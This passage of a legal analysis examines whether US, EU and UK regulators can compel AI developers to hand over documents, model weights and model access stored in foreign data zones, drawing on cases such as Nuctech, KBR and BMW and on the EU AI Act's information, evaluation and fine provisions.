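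A host that had built an industry on promises of confidentiality would have a stronger interest than France had in routine aircraft records. Its interest would be stronger still if the files belonged to a foreign government, and a court would then also have to consider state immunity, which the Egyptian bank had tried to claim.

In the *Bank of Nova Scotia* cases, American courts enforced subpoenas for records held abroad even though foreign law restricted disclosure. The Canadian bank had an office in Miami, where prosecutors served grand jury subpoenas for records held at its Caribbean branches. The bank cited Bahamian secrecy law in the first case and lost in 1982. In the second, a Cayman Islands court ordered the bank not to disclose its records there. The American court still fined it $25,000 a day, for a total of $1.825 million, and a federal appeals court upheld the fine in 1984.

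That year Britain, which handles the Cayman Islands' foreign relations, agreed with the United States on a procedure for handing over Cayman records in drug cases. A host state might make a similar agreement over AI if fines began to drive away its customers.

Companies sometimes win these disputes. In 1987 the appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned a contempt order against a foreign state-owned bank in *In re Sealed Case*. The bank had acted in good faith, it was not under investigation, and the order would have forced it to break another country's law inside that country. A cloud company in a data zone could make the same three arguments against a demand for its customer's files. The developer is in a weaker position because it is the one under investigation.

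A developer that chose the zone to avoid such orders would be in an even weaker position. In *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958), the Supreme Court spared a Swiss company the harshest penalty for failing to produce bank records protected by Swiss law, because it had tried in good faith to obtain them. The Court indicated that the result might have been different if the company had deliberately sought out legal obstacles. Emails or sales material in which a developer praised a zone for keeping regulators away would be damaging evidence that it had done so.

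An American court would therefore probably order a US developer to produce its own records from a data zone, whatever immunity the host had granted. It might hesitate if the host had jailed, or credibly threatened to jail, local employees for complying.

### The European reply

European law addresses the opposite concern, that a foreign order might take data out of Europe without a European authority's approval. Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions by foreign courts and agencies that require a company to hand over personal data. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) quote the article's central rule, that such a decision "may only be recognised or enforceable" if it is based on an international agreement.

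A company may still answer a foreign request without such an agreement if it has a legal basis for disclosing the data and meets the GDPR's separate conditions for sending data outside the EU. The board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, explains this in its final guidelines, published in June 2025. Digital Policy Alert summarises them in *European Data Protection Board adopted guidelines on data transfers to third country authorities*. In a brief to the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft case, the European Commission similarly described treaty requests as the preferred route but not the only one.

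If the Federal Trade Commission asked a developer's Dublin subsidiary for users' conversations with a chatbot, the subsidiary would have to justify both the disclosure and the transfer. It could be fined up to 4% of its group's worldwide turnover for failing to do so. It could answer much of the request with names and other identifying details removed. Article 48 does not cover test results that contain no personal data. Whether it covers a model's weights is less clear, because a model can sometimes reproduce personal data from its training, and the board has said that regulators must judge each model separately.

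An American judge would treat Article 48 of the GDPR like any other blocking law and weigh it against the need for the evidence. In *Finjan v. Zscaler* (2019), a patent case, a court in California ordered a company to produce an employee's emails from Britain even though the company had objected under the GDPR.

Microsoft's own testimony suggests that storing data in Europe does not necessarily put it beyond the US government's reach. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French public bodies' data to the US government without France's agreement. Speaking under oath about the company's legal duties, Carniaux said that he could not, but added that this had never happened.

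France has responded by certifying cloud services under its SecNumCloud scheme, which requires legal and technical safeguards against demands from outside the EU. EconoTimes' *Reuters: Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections* (2026) reports that the European Commission proposed EU-wide criteria for cloud sovereignty in June 2026. Member states aim to adopt the law in late 2027. The article also describes a memo of 23 November 2026 in which Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, told diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act abroad by 19 December. He argued that concern about the Act was supporting rules that could shut American companies out of public contracts.

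European authorities nevertheless use similar powers. New EU rules on electronic evidence took effect on 18 August 2026. They let authorities in one member state send a binding order directly to a service provider in another (Judge-Raza 2026, *EU e-Evidence*). Like the CLOUD Act, these rules are for criminal cases. The Commission has made comparable demands in its own investigations, notably for emails that the Chinese scanner maker Nuctech kept in China. The European objection to the CLOUD Act is therefore more about who issues cross-border orders and what safeguards apply than about the orders crossing borders.

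### When the customer holds the keys

In many cloud services the company creates and stores the encryption keys, so it can comply with a warrant in full. Some services let the customer supply a key, but the company's systems still use it to open the files. The company may therefore be able to decrypt them, even though it advertises that the customer controls the key.

If the key never leaves the customer's equipment, however, a warrant would produce the customer's data only in encrypted form, along with billing records and other details the provider needs to run its service. The Department of Justice acknowledges that the CLOUD Act creates no new power to make providers decrypt data. Congress also required that agreements with other countries under the Act neither oblige providers to be able to decrypt data nor prevent them from decrypting it.

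This protection works well for archived training logs or an old version of a model. It works less well for a model in use, because ordinary chips can only compute with unencrypted weights, which someone with administrative control of the machine could copy from its memory. Newer chips offer "confidential computing", which encrypts the working memory and is designed to keep even the cloud company out, though a developer has to trust the chip maker's design.

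It is unclear whether an American court could make a cloud company copy weights from a running machine. The 1986 Act mainly covers disclosing stored material, but this order would require the company to break into a customer's system. In 2016, the FBI similarly demanded that Apple write new software to unlock a dead gunman's phone. The FBI withdrew the demand after finding another way to unlock the phone, so no higher court ruled on it.

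Customer-held keys do not protect a developer from an order addressed to it. A US court can require the company to decrypt its own files, and a company, unlike a person, cannot refuse on the ground that the contents might incriminate it. If the developer moved its keys to a foreign subsidiary, it would face the same argument over whether it controls them as it would over the weights.

The developer could also give half of the key to an independent company or a government agency in the host state, so that its American staff could not decrypt the weights alone. A judge could not force the staff to do something they were unable to do, but could still punish the developer for setting up the arrangement. The developer would then need the other key-holder's cooperation whenever it wanted to restart its model.

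## European and British regulators' demands for documents held abroad

In April 2024, inspectors from the European Commission visited the Warsaw and Rotterdam offices of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and asked for employees' emails. Nuctech replied that the emails were on servers in China. This case resembles an AI regulator's situation more closely than the American warrant cases do, because the Commission wanted a company's own records for an administrative investigation of its business in Europe.

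### Nuctech's mailboxes

The Commission was using the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, a 2022 EU law against subsidies from non-EU governments that distort competition in Europe. Nuctech's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries said that the employees in question were Chinese citizens and that the parent company stored their emails in China. The Commission told the subsidiaries to preserve the mailboxes and hand them over by 27 May. On 29 May the subsidiaries asked the General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, to annul the inspection decision and the demands that followed it, and to suspend the inspection until it ruled.

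A developer in a data zone could reuse two of their arguments. They argued first that the Commission cannot extend an investigation outside the EU, and that the regulation lets inspectors ask only for information the inspected company can access. They also argued that disclosure would break Chinese law. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. Someone who discloses state secrets without approval can go to prison for up to seven years.

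In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), Marc van der Woude, president of the General Court of the European Union, refused to suspend the Commission's inspection. Under competition law, the Commission can act against conduct abroad that has foreseeable, immediate and substantial effects in the EU. He wrote that the Commission must be able to request information from companies outside the EU to find out whether their conduct has such effects. Otherwise, he reasoned, companies could obstruct its investigations by storing their data abroad.

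He also found that Nuctech's subsidiaries had not explained why their staff could not open the emails, for example on laptops connected to the Chinese servers. All the Chinese laws they cited allowed disclosure with official permission, but they had not shown that anyone had asked for it. Nor had they shown that the mailboxes contained any state secrets, or suggested a lawful way to provide the information.

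Van der Woude added that the validity of the Commission's demand depended on EU law, not Chinese law. Because Nuctech had chosen to do business in the EU, in principle it could not use another country's rules to avoid the EU's. It could store its emails anywhere, but it could not use their location as a reason to refuse access.

### What the interim orders settle

An interim order decides only what happens until the court gives judgment. To get a suspension, a company must show that its case has some apparent merit, that it urgently needs protection from serious and irreparable harm, and that its interests outweigh the public interest in avoiding a delay. Van der Woude ruled against Nuctech on all three, but said he was not prejudging the main case. He also dismissed three of its five arguments, including one about the privacy of business premises, because the application gave each only one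 sentence, though the full court can still consider them properly.

Nuctech appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. MLex's *Nuctech loses interim case at EU Court of Justice against subsidy raid* (2025) reports that a judge there rejected the appeal in March 2025 because the company had not shown urgency. Failing any one condition for interim relief is enough to lose, so the decision does not endorse van der Woude's views on data stored abroad.

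The two orders therefore let the Commission keep demanding the mailboxes while the case continued. They did not settle whether inspectors may require a European subsidiary to fetch files from its parent's servers, or whether a company could be excused for refusing if it clearly proved that foreign law prohibited it from complying.

The General Court heard the main case on 14 April 2026. VBB, the law firm that represents Nuctech, says in its note *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026) that the case is the first challenge to an inspection decision under the regulation. Crofts (2026) reports in *Nuctech's IT choices in focus as EU judges weigh demands* that Nuctech's lawyers defended a company's freedom to organise its own IT systems. The Commission's lawyers replied that companies active in the European market must follow its rules and not hinder investigations. By early December 2026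 there was no sign of a judgment.

Nuctech's best argument may be the contrast between two articles of the regulation. Article 14, which the Commission used, covers inspections inside the EU. Article 15 lets the Commission inspect premises in another country only if it notifies that country's government and the government does not object. By demanding files in China under Article 14, the Commission could get much of what an inspection there would provide without giving China the chance to object. The Commission can answer that no inspector entered China and that the employees used these mailboxes for their daily work in Europe. American judges disagreed on a very similar question in the Microsoft case.

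### China forbids compliance

In April 2026 China adopted a regulation against what it considers improper uses of foreign jurisdiction. The justice ministry first used it on 15 May, a month after the Nuctech hearing, to ban any organisation or individual from carrying out or helping with the Commission's cross-border measures. China's commerce ministry also accused the Commission of making Chinese banks supply large amounts of unrelated information. The Commission responded that its rules treat all companies equally, according to The Daily Tribune's *China urges non-compliance with EU probe of scanner firm Nuctech*.

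Violating the ban can lead to fines, trade restrictions, and limits on travel and on sending data abroad, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *China Designates EC FSR Measures during EC Investigation of Nuctech* (Laprévote, Kaniecki and colleagues, 2026). Foreigners who help carry out the EC measures could have their assets frozen. Chinese companies that lose money because someone else complied with the measures can sue for damages in Chinese courts.

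Mei (2026) argues in *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition* that Nuctech can resolve the conflict only by asking the Chinese justice ministry for an exemption. Mei considers enforcement against European companies with no assets in China "largely symbolic". This may be true of Nuctech's European subsidiaries, but the parent company and the staff who run its servers are in China, where the government can easily punish them.

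Mei also says that the ban would not be an effective defence under EU law. This is probably right, but Mei's main European authority is van der Woude's interim order, and van der Woude did not rule out weighing foreign legal risks in exceptional cases. In 2024 he could cite Nuctech's failure to show that Chinese law applied to the emails. Nuctech now has a published ban that names the investigation, though it would still have to show that it had sought an exemption and the ministry had refused. A court might also be suspicious of a ban that a state issued to protect a company it owns.

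The ban may not help Nuctech in its existing case, because EU courts judge a decision by the facts as they stood when the Commission adopted it, and it adopted this one in April 2024. The ban would matter more if the Commission fined Nuctech for continuing to refuse or made a new demand.

On 19 August China issued a similar ban to protect a private company, the online retailer JD.com, prohibiting compliance with the Commission's cross-border measures. The Commission is examining JD.com's planned purchase of Ceconomy, the German owner of the electronics chains MediaMarkt and Saturn, under the same regulation. China Daily's *EU cross-border probe unfair* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 28 May and sent JD.com its formal objections on 22 July. Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026) confirms that China's justice ministry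 relied on the same rules as in the Nuctech case.

The JD.com ban may hurt the company it is meant to protect, because JD.com cannot complete a purchase of this size until the Commission clears it. Missing information could therefore prevent the deal. A developer would have a similar problem if it needed the regulator's approval to keep selling a model in Europe. Nuctech was already selling scanners in Europe, so it had less to lose from a delay.

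### KBR and the Serious Fraud Office

In Britain, whether a demand reaches documents held abroad has depended mainly on what Parliament intended in the particular statute. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which investigates and prosecutes major fraud and bribery, was examining suspected bribery by the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering group. Section 2(3) of the Criminal Justice Act 1987 lets the SFO's director demand documents by written notice without going to a judge, and failure to comply is a crime.

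The SFO wanted documents that the American parent, KBR Inc, held outside the United Kingdom. KBR Inc had no fixed place of business in the country. When one of its executives came to London for a meeting, an SFO officer handed her the notice.

The High Court upheld the notice in 2018. Dechert's *Stop in the name of the Law* (2021) explains that the court allowed the SFO to demand documents from a foreign company that had a "sufficient connection" with the UK. The court found that KBR Inc had such a connection, partly because it had approved and processed some of the suspect payments.

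The UK Supreme Court unanimously overturned that ruling in *R (on the application of KBR, Inc)* (2021). Lord Lloyd-Jones started from the presumption that Parliament does not intend its laws to govern foreigners' conduct abroad. The Act let the SFO send a notice to the person under investigation "or any other person", but he did not think such general words displaced the presumption.

Parliament had also passed several laws on asking foreign governments for evidence, with safeguards such as limits on how investigators could use it. Lord Lloyd-Jones found it improbable that Parliament had built this system while leaving the SFO free to bypass it by sending its own demands abroad. He rejected the High Court's connection test because nothing in the Act supported it. Outside the UK, the SFO has to use the same procedures "as everyone else", according to the UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*.

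McDermott Will & Emery's *UK Serious Fraud Office (SFO) Update* (2021) describes the KBR ruling as covering foreign companies that have no registered office in the UK and do no business there. The ruling does not let a British company withhold its own documents by storing them abroad, so a developer incorporated in London could not rely on it to keep test results in Riyadh from the SFO.

### Volkswagen, BMW and the competition regulator

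The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British competition law, had more success with a different statute, the Competition Act 1998. Section 26 lets it require "any person" to produce documents. The CMA suspected carmakers of coordinating illegally over the recycling of old vehicles. Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Spiele ohne Grenzen?* quotes the notice to BMW, which named the British subsidiary, the German parent and every other company in the same "undertaking". In competition law, an undertaking is an economic unit that can include a parent and the subsidiaries it controls.

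BMW's British subsidiary said that it could not access or call for documents held by its foreign parent and sister companies. The parent refused to answer because its lawyers had advised that the CMA had no power over it. Volkswagen's German parent took the same position. The dispute was over documents that only the German companies could provide. Travers Smith points out in a legal briefing that nobody contested the British subsidiaries' duty to produce foreign documents under their own control.

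In February 2023, the High Court and the Competition Appeal Tribunal ruled for the carmakers in a joint judgment. They called the CMA's reading "aggressively extraterritorial" because a single notice could require companies throughout a multinational group to respond.

The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that judgment on 17 January 2024. According to Brick Court Chambers, whose barristers argued for both sides, the court held that the words "any person" have no implied territorial limit. The Act's definition of "person" includes an undertaking, so a notice to an undertaking binds the whole of it. BMW could not avoid the notice by having a separate German company hold the documents.

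The purpose of the Competition Act made a large difference in the CMA's case. Wording alone does not fully explain why the CMA won and the SFO lost, since the SFO's statute also referred to "any other person". The Act's ban on anticompetitive agreements already applied to foreign companies that carried out such agreements in Britain, but the CMA could not have properly investigated those companies without the power to demand their documents. According to LexBlog, the Court of Appeal called this a "gaping lacuna". Menon (2024) reports in *UK watchdog's information request to BMW in Germany was lawful* that the judges also worried about giving conspirators a "perverse incentive" to organise offshore.

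In early 2024, competition lawyers were waiting to hear whether the carmakers would appeal to the Supreme Court, the New Law Journal reported. There is no sign that the court heard the case. BMW, Volkswagen and other carmakers settled the underlying investigation in April 2025, and the CMA imposed fines totalling more than £77 million.

Macfarlanes' *A win for the CMA* noted after the ruling that a bill already before Parliament would close the gap the lower courts had found. That bill became the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which removed most of the doubt by expressly allowing the CMA to send notices abroad in defined circumstances. The Court of Appeal's reasoning is now most useful to regulators whose own statutes do not mention foreign companies.

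### British courts and foreign secrecy laws

Neither KBR nor the carmakers' case depended on a foreign law that banned disclosure. Civil lawsuits are the best guide to how a British court would treat such a law.

In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2019), an Iranian bank was suing the British government over sanctions, and the government wanted unredacted customer records. The bank said handing them over would be a crime in Iran. The Court of Appeal held that a foreign law cannot override an English court's power to order disclosure. A judge should weigh the real risk of prosecution abroad against the importance of the documents, and can reduce the risk by limiting who may see them. The court upheld the order to disclose the records, with access limited to a small group of people.

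In *Servier* (2013), the court had rejected objections based on the French blocking law because France was unlikely to prosecute. China's ban on helping the Commission would be harder to dismiss on that ground, since the Chinese government had named the investigation and threatened penalties.

These companies were parties to lawsuits, and Bank Mellat had brought its own. A regulator's statute may excuse a person with a good reason for not complying, and a court might then consider the foreign risk when setting a penalty. But if the statute covers the company and the documents, a British judge would probably ask for the same kind of evidence as van der Woude did, such as proof that the prohibition applies to these files and that the company has looked for a lawful way to provide them.

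### How the cases would apply to a data zone

| | Nuctech | KBR | Volkswagen and BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the power | Information the inspected company can access | A notice to the person under investigation "or any other person" | A notice to "any person", including an undertaking |
| Local subsidiary | It received the demand | It existed, but the demand went to the parent | The notice covered it and the parent together |
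| Control over the files | The subsidiaries did not prove that they lacked access | The American parent held them | The German parents held them |
| Foreign prohibition | Not proved in 2024; express ban since May 2026 | Not an issue | Not an issue |
| Penalty for refusing | Percentage of turnover | Criminal prosecution | Small fixed and daily fines at the time |

A regulator could use the reasoning about effects almost unchanged against a developer in a data zone. A model sold across the EU affects people there, whether its records are in Beijing or Riyadh. Van der Woude's concern about companies hiding data abroad is even more relevant to a place that advertises protection from foreign authorities. But his reasoning relied partly on employees' use of the emails for daily work in Europe. Engineers in the Gulf might create and use training logs that no one in Europe ever opens, so a regulator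 would have to rely more on the model's effects than on where its records were used.

A court would have to interpret each AI law separately, including Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act, which let the Commission request information and evaluate models. If a law covers developers who sell into a country from abroad, the regulator can argue, as the CMA did, that its power to demand documents must cover them too. The KBR ruling would be a greater obstacle if the law mentioned only "any person" and the government already had a treaty procedure for getting the evidence. Few such procedures cover AI regulation, so the comparison with KBR is weaker.

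The concept of an undertaking would help a regulator reach a parent company, or a subsidiary that a developer set up only to sign a hosting contract in a data zone. It would not make an independent data-centre operator part of the developer's business. A regulator also cannot assume its own statute uses the concept. If the statute does not, a sales subsidiary might have to produce only the files under its own control. UK Supreme Court records show that KBR Inc had several British subsidiaries, but their presence did not make the American parent subject to the notice.

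A European subsidiary's control over the files would often depend on what they were. If safety staff in Dublin can open test reports on a server in Riyadh, the developer can hardly claim that the Dublin office lacks access. That claim would be more credible for model weights, which few of its staff should be able to copy. A regulator should therefore address a demand for weights, or for a test of the model, to the company that controls them. The regulator should also order the developer early on to preserve the files and its staff's access to them, so that nobody can cut off the Dublin office after the inquiry begins.

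Inviolability does not forbid disclosure, so it would give a developer a weaker excuse than Nuctech had. Under the Saudi draft, for example, the developer would have to identify a separate law against disclosure, show that it covered the records, and explain what permission it had sought and from whom. If both the host and the designated state controlled disclosure, the developer might need permission from both. A new ban aimed at a particular investigation, like China's, would be a much more serious obstacle than the zone's immunity.

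The regulator's own law sets the penalties. Under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation, the Commission can fine a company that obstructs an inspection up to 1% of its annual turnover, plus up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Scanning for foreign subsidies*. For a developer with €20 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be €200 million, plus about €2.7 million a day. In July 2026 the Commission accused the Chinese-owned retailer Temu of withholding information during an inspection, according to Euronews' *Temu accused of obstructing EU inspection in Ireland* (2026).

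The CMA had far less leverage over BMW. Slaughter and May's *BMW AG v CMA ruling* reports that the CMA imposed the maximum penalty of £30,000 plus £15,000 a day, which comes to about £5.5 million a year. BMW's revenue in 2022 was more than €140 billion, so it could easily afford to refuse while it went to court. The 2024 Act raised the limits to 1% of worldwide annual turnover and 5% of daily turnover. An AI regulator that can impose only small fixed fines could wait years for documents even if it won every argument about jurisdiction.

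The Commission can also proceed without the documents. Article 16 of the Foreign Subsidies Regulation allows it to decide a case on the available facts if a company does not cooperate, and the result may be worse for the company than if it had cooperated. In December 2025 the Commission moved Nuctech's case to an in-depth investigation while the dispute over the mailboxes was still in court. Relying on available facts works fairly well for subsidies, because contracts, accounts and rival bids can show whether a company received unfair help. A regulator that wanted to know whether an AI model could help someone build a weapon would find it harder to replace the developer's test results, unless it could test the model itself.

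## The EU AI Office's power to demand documents and test models

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documents and test the model they describe. The AI Office does this work, and the Act treats the Office and the Commission as one body. The rules cover general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task and be built into other companies' products. They apply to the model's provider, which is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. A developer based anywhere in the world can avoid most of these duties only by never offering the model in the EU.

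The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to the Commission's powers to investigate general-purpose models or to the fines for obstructing it.

### The documents a provider must already have

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to "draw up and keep up-to-date the technical documentation of the model", including how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider must prepare this file in advance, give it to the AI Office on request, and "cooperate as necessary" with the Commission.

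Annex XI of the Act lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, including the model's architecture and number of parameters, the training methods and main design choices, the type and origin of the training data, and the computing power and energy used in training. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The provider of a model with systemic risk must also describe its evaluations, their results, and any adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

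The annex requires a provider to state how many parameters a model has, but not their values, so the provider can complete the file without including the weights, which make up nearly all of the parameters. It can also leave out source code, training logs and raw test answers. If a provider reported that its model refused to help with a cyberattack in 95 of 100 attempts, the Office would still need the raw answers to see what the model did in the other five.

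A developer that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare this file unless the model poses systemic risk. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act.

### The representative's copy

A provider established outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative can be a subsidiary or an outside firm. Article 54 requires it to "keep a copy of the technical documentation" available to the Office for 10 years after the model goes on the market. It must also check that the provider has drawn up the documentation, supply other information that shows compliance if the Office gives reasons for asking, and cooperate with the Office's investigations. The Office may write to the representative instead of the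 provider.

A data zone protects this copy less than any other document. The copy is on EU territory before any dispute begins, and the private firm that holds it has agreed in writing to provide it. To keep it from the Office, a host state would have to stop the provider from exporting it, and the provider could then not lawfully sell the model in the EU.

The representative's copy may be out of date. Article 53 requires the provider to keep the documentation current, but Article 54 sets no schedule for sending the representative new versions. The Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on providers, not representatives, so a representative that delays risks damage to its reputation more than financial loss.

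A representative that has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must end its mandate and immediately tell the Office why. This notice would be a useful warning, especially if the provider had begun refusing to send documents from a zone. But the Act does not specify who keeps the representative's copy of the documents after it resigns, so the Office should collect that copy early in an inquiry.

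OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to send the AI Office a safety report on each model that poses systemic risk. A provider that has not signed must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act.

### Requests for information

If the file leaves questions open, Article 91 lets the Commission request "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". This could cover training logs, raw test results, internal emails about a dangerous ability, and the provider's contract with a data zone. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent.

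A case can also start with a complaint. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains how companies that build products on someone else's model can report a breach. Such a company may have records of what the model did stored on its own computers in Europe, and a foreign data zone cannot protect those records.

Article 91 does not mention where the information is held or whether foreign law forbids its disclosure. The main limit is that the information must be "necessary". A provider whose model poses no systemic risk has few safety duties under the Act, so it could reasonably object to a demand for years of training logs. The Office has a much stronger case for demanding them if the model poses systemic risk, because Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and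 protect both the model and its "physical infrastructure" from attack. The duty to protect them lets the Office ask who can enter the server hall in a data zone and who holds the encryption keys.

The Commission has no express power to order the provider of a general-purpose model to preserve records. If the Office fears that a provider will delete its training logs, it would do better to request the logs immediately. A provider that then deleted them would at least be failing to comply with the request, and the Commission can fine it for that.

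### Access to the model

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, lets the Office evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act if the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, even if it has not requested documents. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

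Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but it does not mention the model's weights. An API, or application programming interface, lets one computer send questions to a model on another and receive its answers.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure, lists access to model weights, source code and "the infrastructure used for hosting" the model. It also lists internal access and the ability to inspect and change the model's state while using it. The Commission may ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules entered into force on 10 August 2026.

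The Commission has the better argument on whether the Act lets it demand access to a model's weights. "Further appropriate technical means" is an open phrase, and the word "including" shows that source code is only an example. Some evaluations are also hard to do without the weights, such as testing what a model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. An implementing regulation may fill in the details of a law but may not amend it, and a provider could argue that adding weights amends the Act, because Parliament and the member states chose to mention source code and not weights. Access must also be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", so the Commission would have to explain why an API was not enough. A copy of the weights in Brussels would be the hardest form of access to justify, because the copy could be stolen and used.

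The implementing regulation also requires providers to keep the access free of "technical or other constraints that materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The words "or other" seem to cover contracts and perhaps foreign law, as well as technical problems such as slow connections. A provider that signs a hosting contract barring outsiders from its servers may therefore have created such a constraint. The provider can answer that no company can guarantee what a foreign government will allow. That argument is reasonable if the host country adopts a ban later, but much weaker if the ban was already in force when the provider chose the site.

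The Commission may require a provider to switch off logging that would record the Commission's tests. This reduces the risk that an American authority could obtain the Office's test questions from a Saudi hub. However, the requirement applies only to the provider, so the company that runs the hub could still keep its own network records.

### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

Article 93 lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". It can ask the provider to comply with its documentation duties and appoint a representative. It can ask for steps to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

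The Commission can request risk-reduction measures only if an evaluation has raised enough concern about the model, which gives a provider a reason to refuse access. Article 93 attaches no such condition to restriction or withdrawal. It would be odd if the Commission could take a model off the market but not ask for a better filter. A provider would make that argument in court and add that withdrawal is disproportionate without proof of danger. The Commission could reply that the proof is missing because the provider withheld it. The EU courts have not decided the point.

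The Act describes these steps as requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. A provider can also carry them out from anywhere. It can withdraw a model that runs in the Gulf by no longer serving European customers, without anyone entering the zone. Recalling a model is harder if customers in Europe have already downloaded its weights.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation lets the Commission take interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. The Commission must find a likely infringement and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A refusal to cooperate could be the infringement, but the risk of damage would be harder to show for a model that nobody outside the company has tested, unless it had already caused trouble in public. Interim measures are also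 open to legal challenge, because the Act itself does not mention them for general-purpose models.

### Fines without a daily penalty

*Article 101*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, caps fines at 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the Act's rules, fails to answer a request, gives a false or incomplete answer, ignores a measure under Article 93, or does not give access to the model. A company that refuses access because of the host country's law still refuses intentionally, so that law would probably affect only the size of the fine.

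Article 101 leaves some doubt about whose turnover counts. The Act's general penalties article uses the word "undertaking", which in EU competition law can cover a whole corporate group, but Article 101 refers only to providers and "their" turnover. If a large developer made a small subsidiary with a turnover of €200 million the official provider of its model, 3% would be €6 million, so the ceiling would be €15 million. The Commission would surely argue that the group's turnover counts, and that the parent is the real provider if it developed the model and its name is on the product.

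The Act does not clearly allow a daily penalty for a provider that keeps refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model. Article 101 covers how to set the amount of a "fine or periodic penalty payment", but no provision lets the Commission impose periodic payments on providers of general-purpose models. The implementing regulation also mentions these payments in its rules on time limits. Both references look like leftovers from drafting. EU courts expect a clear legal basis for a penalty, so it would be risky for the Commission to rely on them.

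It could instead fine the provider for the first refusal, send a new request, and fine the provider again for a second refusal. The provider would argue that this punishes it twice for the same conduct, and whether that argument would succeed is uncertain.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission normally has five years to act, but for a continuing refusal that period starts only when the refusal ends. Each request for documents or access restarts the five years, up to a total of ten years, plus any time spent in court. A provider would have to stall for a very long time to escape a fine, and by then the model under investigation would no longer be in use.

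### No right to inspect a provider's offices

The Commission has no power to inspect premises under the rules for general-purpose models. Articles 88 to 94 provide for monitoring, requests, evaluations and corrective measures, but none of them mentions entering a building or searching a computer. Article 89 lets the Office take "the necessary actions to monitor" compliance. A court would be unlikely to read a right of entry into those words, because EU law requires a clear legal basis for entering business premises and legislators wrote one in detail elsewhere in the same Act.

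The Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), puts the Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a developer's own chatbot, and of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. For these systems, officials may enter the company's premises "located in the Union", examine and copy data on any medium, question staff, and seal rooms and records. The Office can also order the company to keep documents and impose daily penalties if it disobeys.

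Even this power would not let officials visit a data centre in the Gulf, but they could ask an employee in a Dublin office to open a file stored at that data centre, much as the Commission did with Nuctech's mailboxes.

The Office might inspect a developer over its chatbot in order to find records about the underlying model. The Omnibus says that the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, which include enforcing the rules on models. But an inspection must have a stated subject. In *Dow Benelux* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use what it finds for a different purpose, though it may open a new inquiry into something it comes across by chance. An ordinary chatbot also has few duties of its own under the Act. One is to tell users that it is a machine, and checking this would be weak grounds for copying the underlying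 model's test logs. The duties for high-risk systems begin only in December 2027.

The Commission has broader powers in competition cases, under Regulation 1/2003, and over very large online platforms and search engines, under the Digital Services Act.

| | General-purpose models | AI systems under the Office's control | Competition law | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must provide information | The provider or its representative | The system's provider, or a user of the system in the same group | Any company, including one not under suspicion | The platform, and other businesses likely to know |
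| Inspection of premises | None | The company's premises in the EU | Business premises, and private homes with a judge's approval | Premises of the platform or another person concerned |
| Maximum fine for refusing information the company must provide | 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% of yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 1% of yearly turnover | 1% of yearly turnover |
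| Daily penalty for continued refusal | None clearly provided | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |

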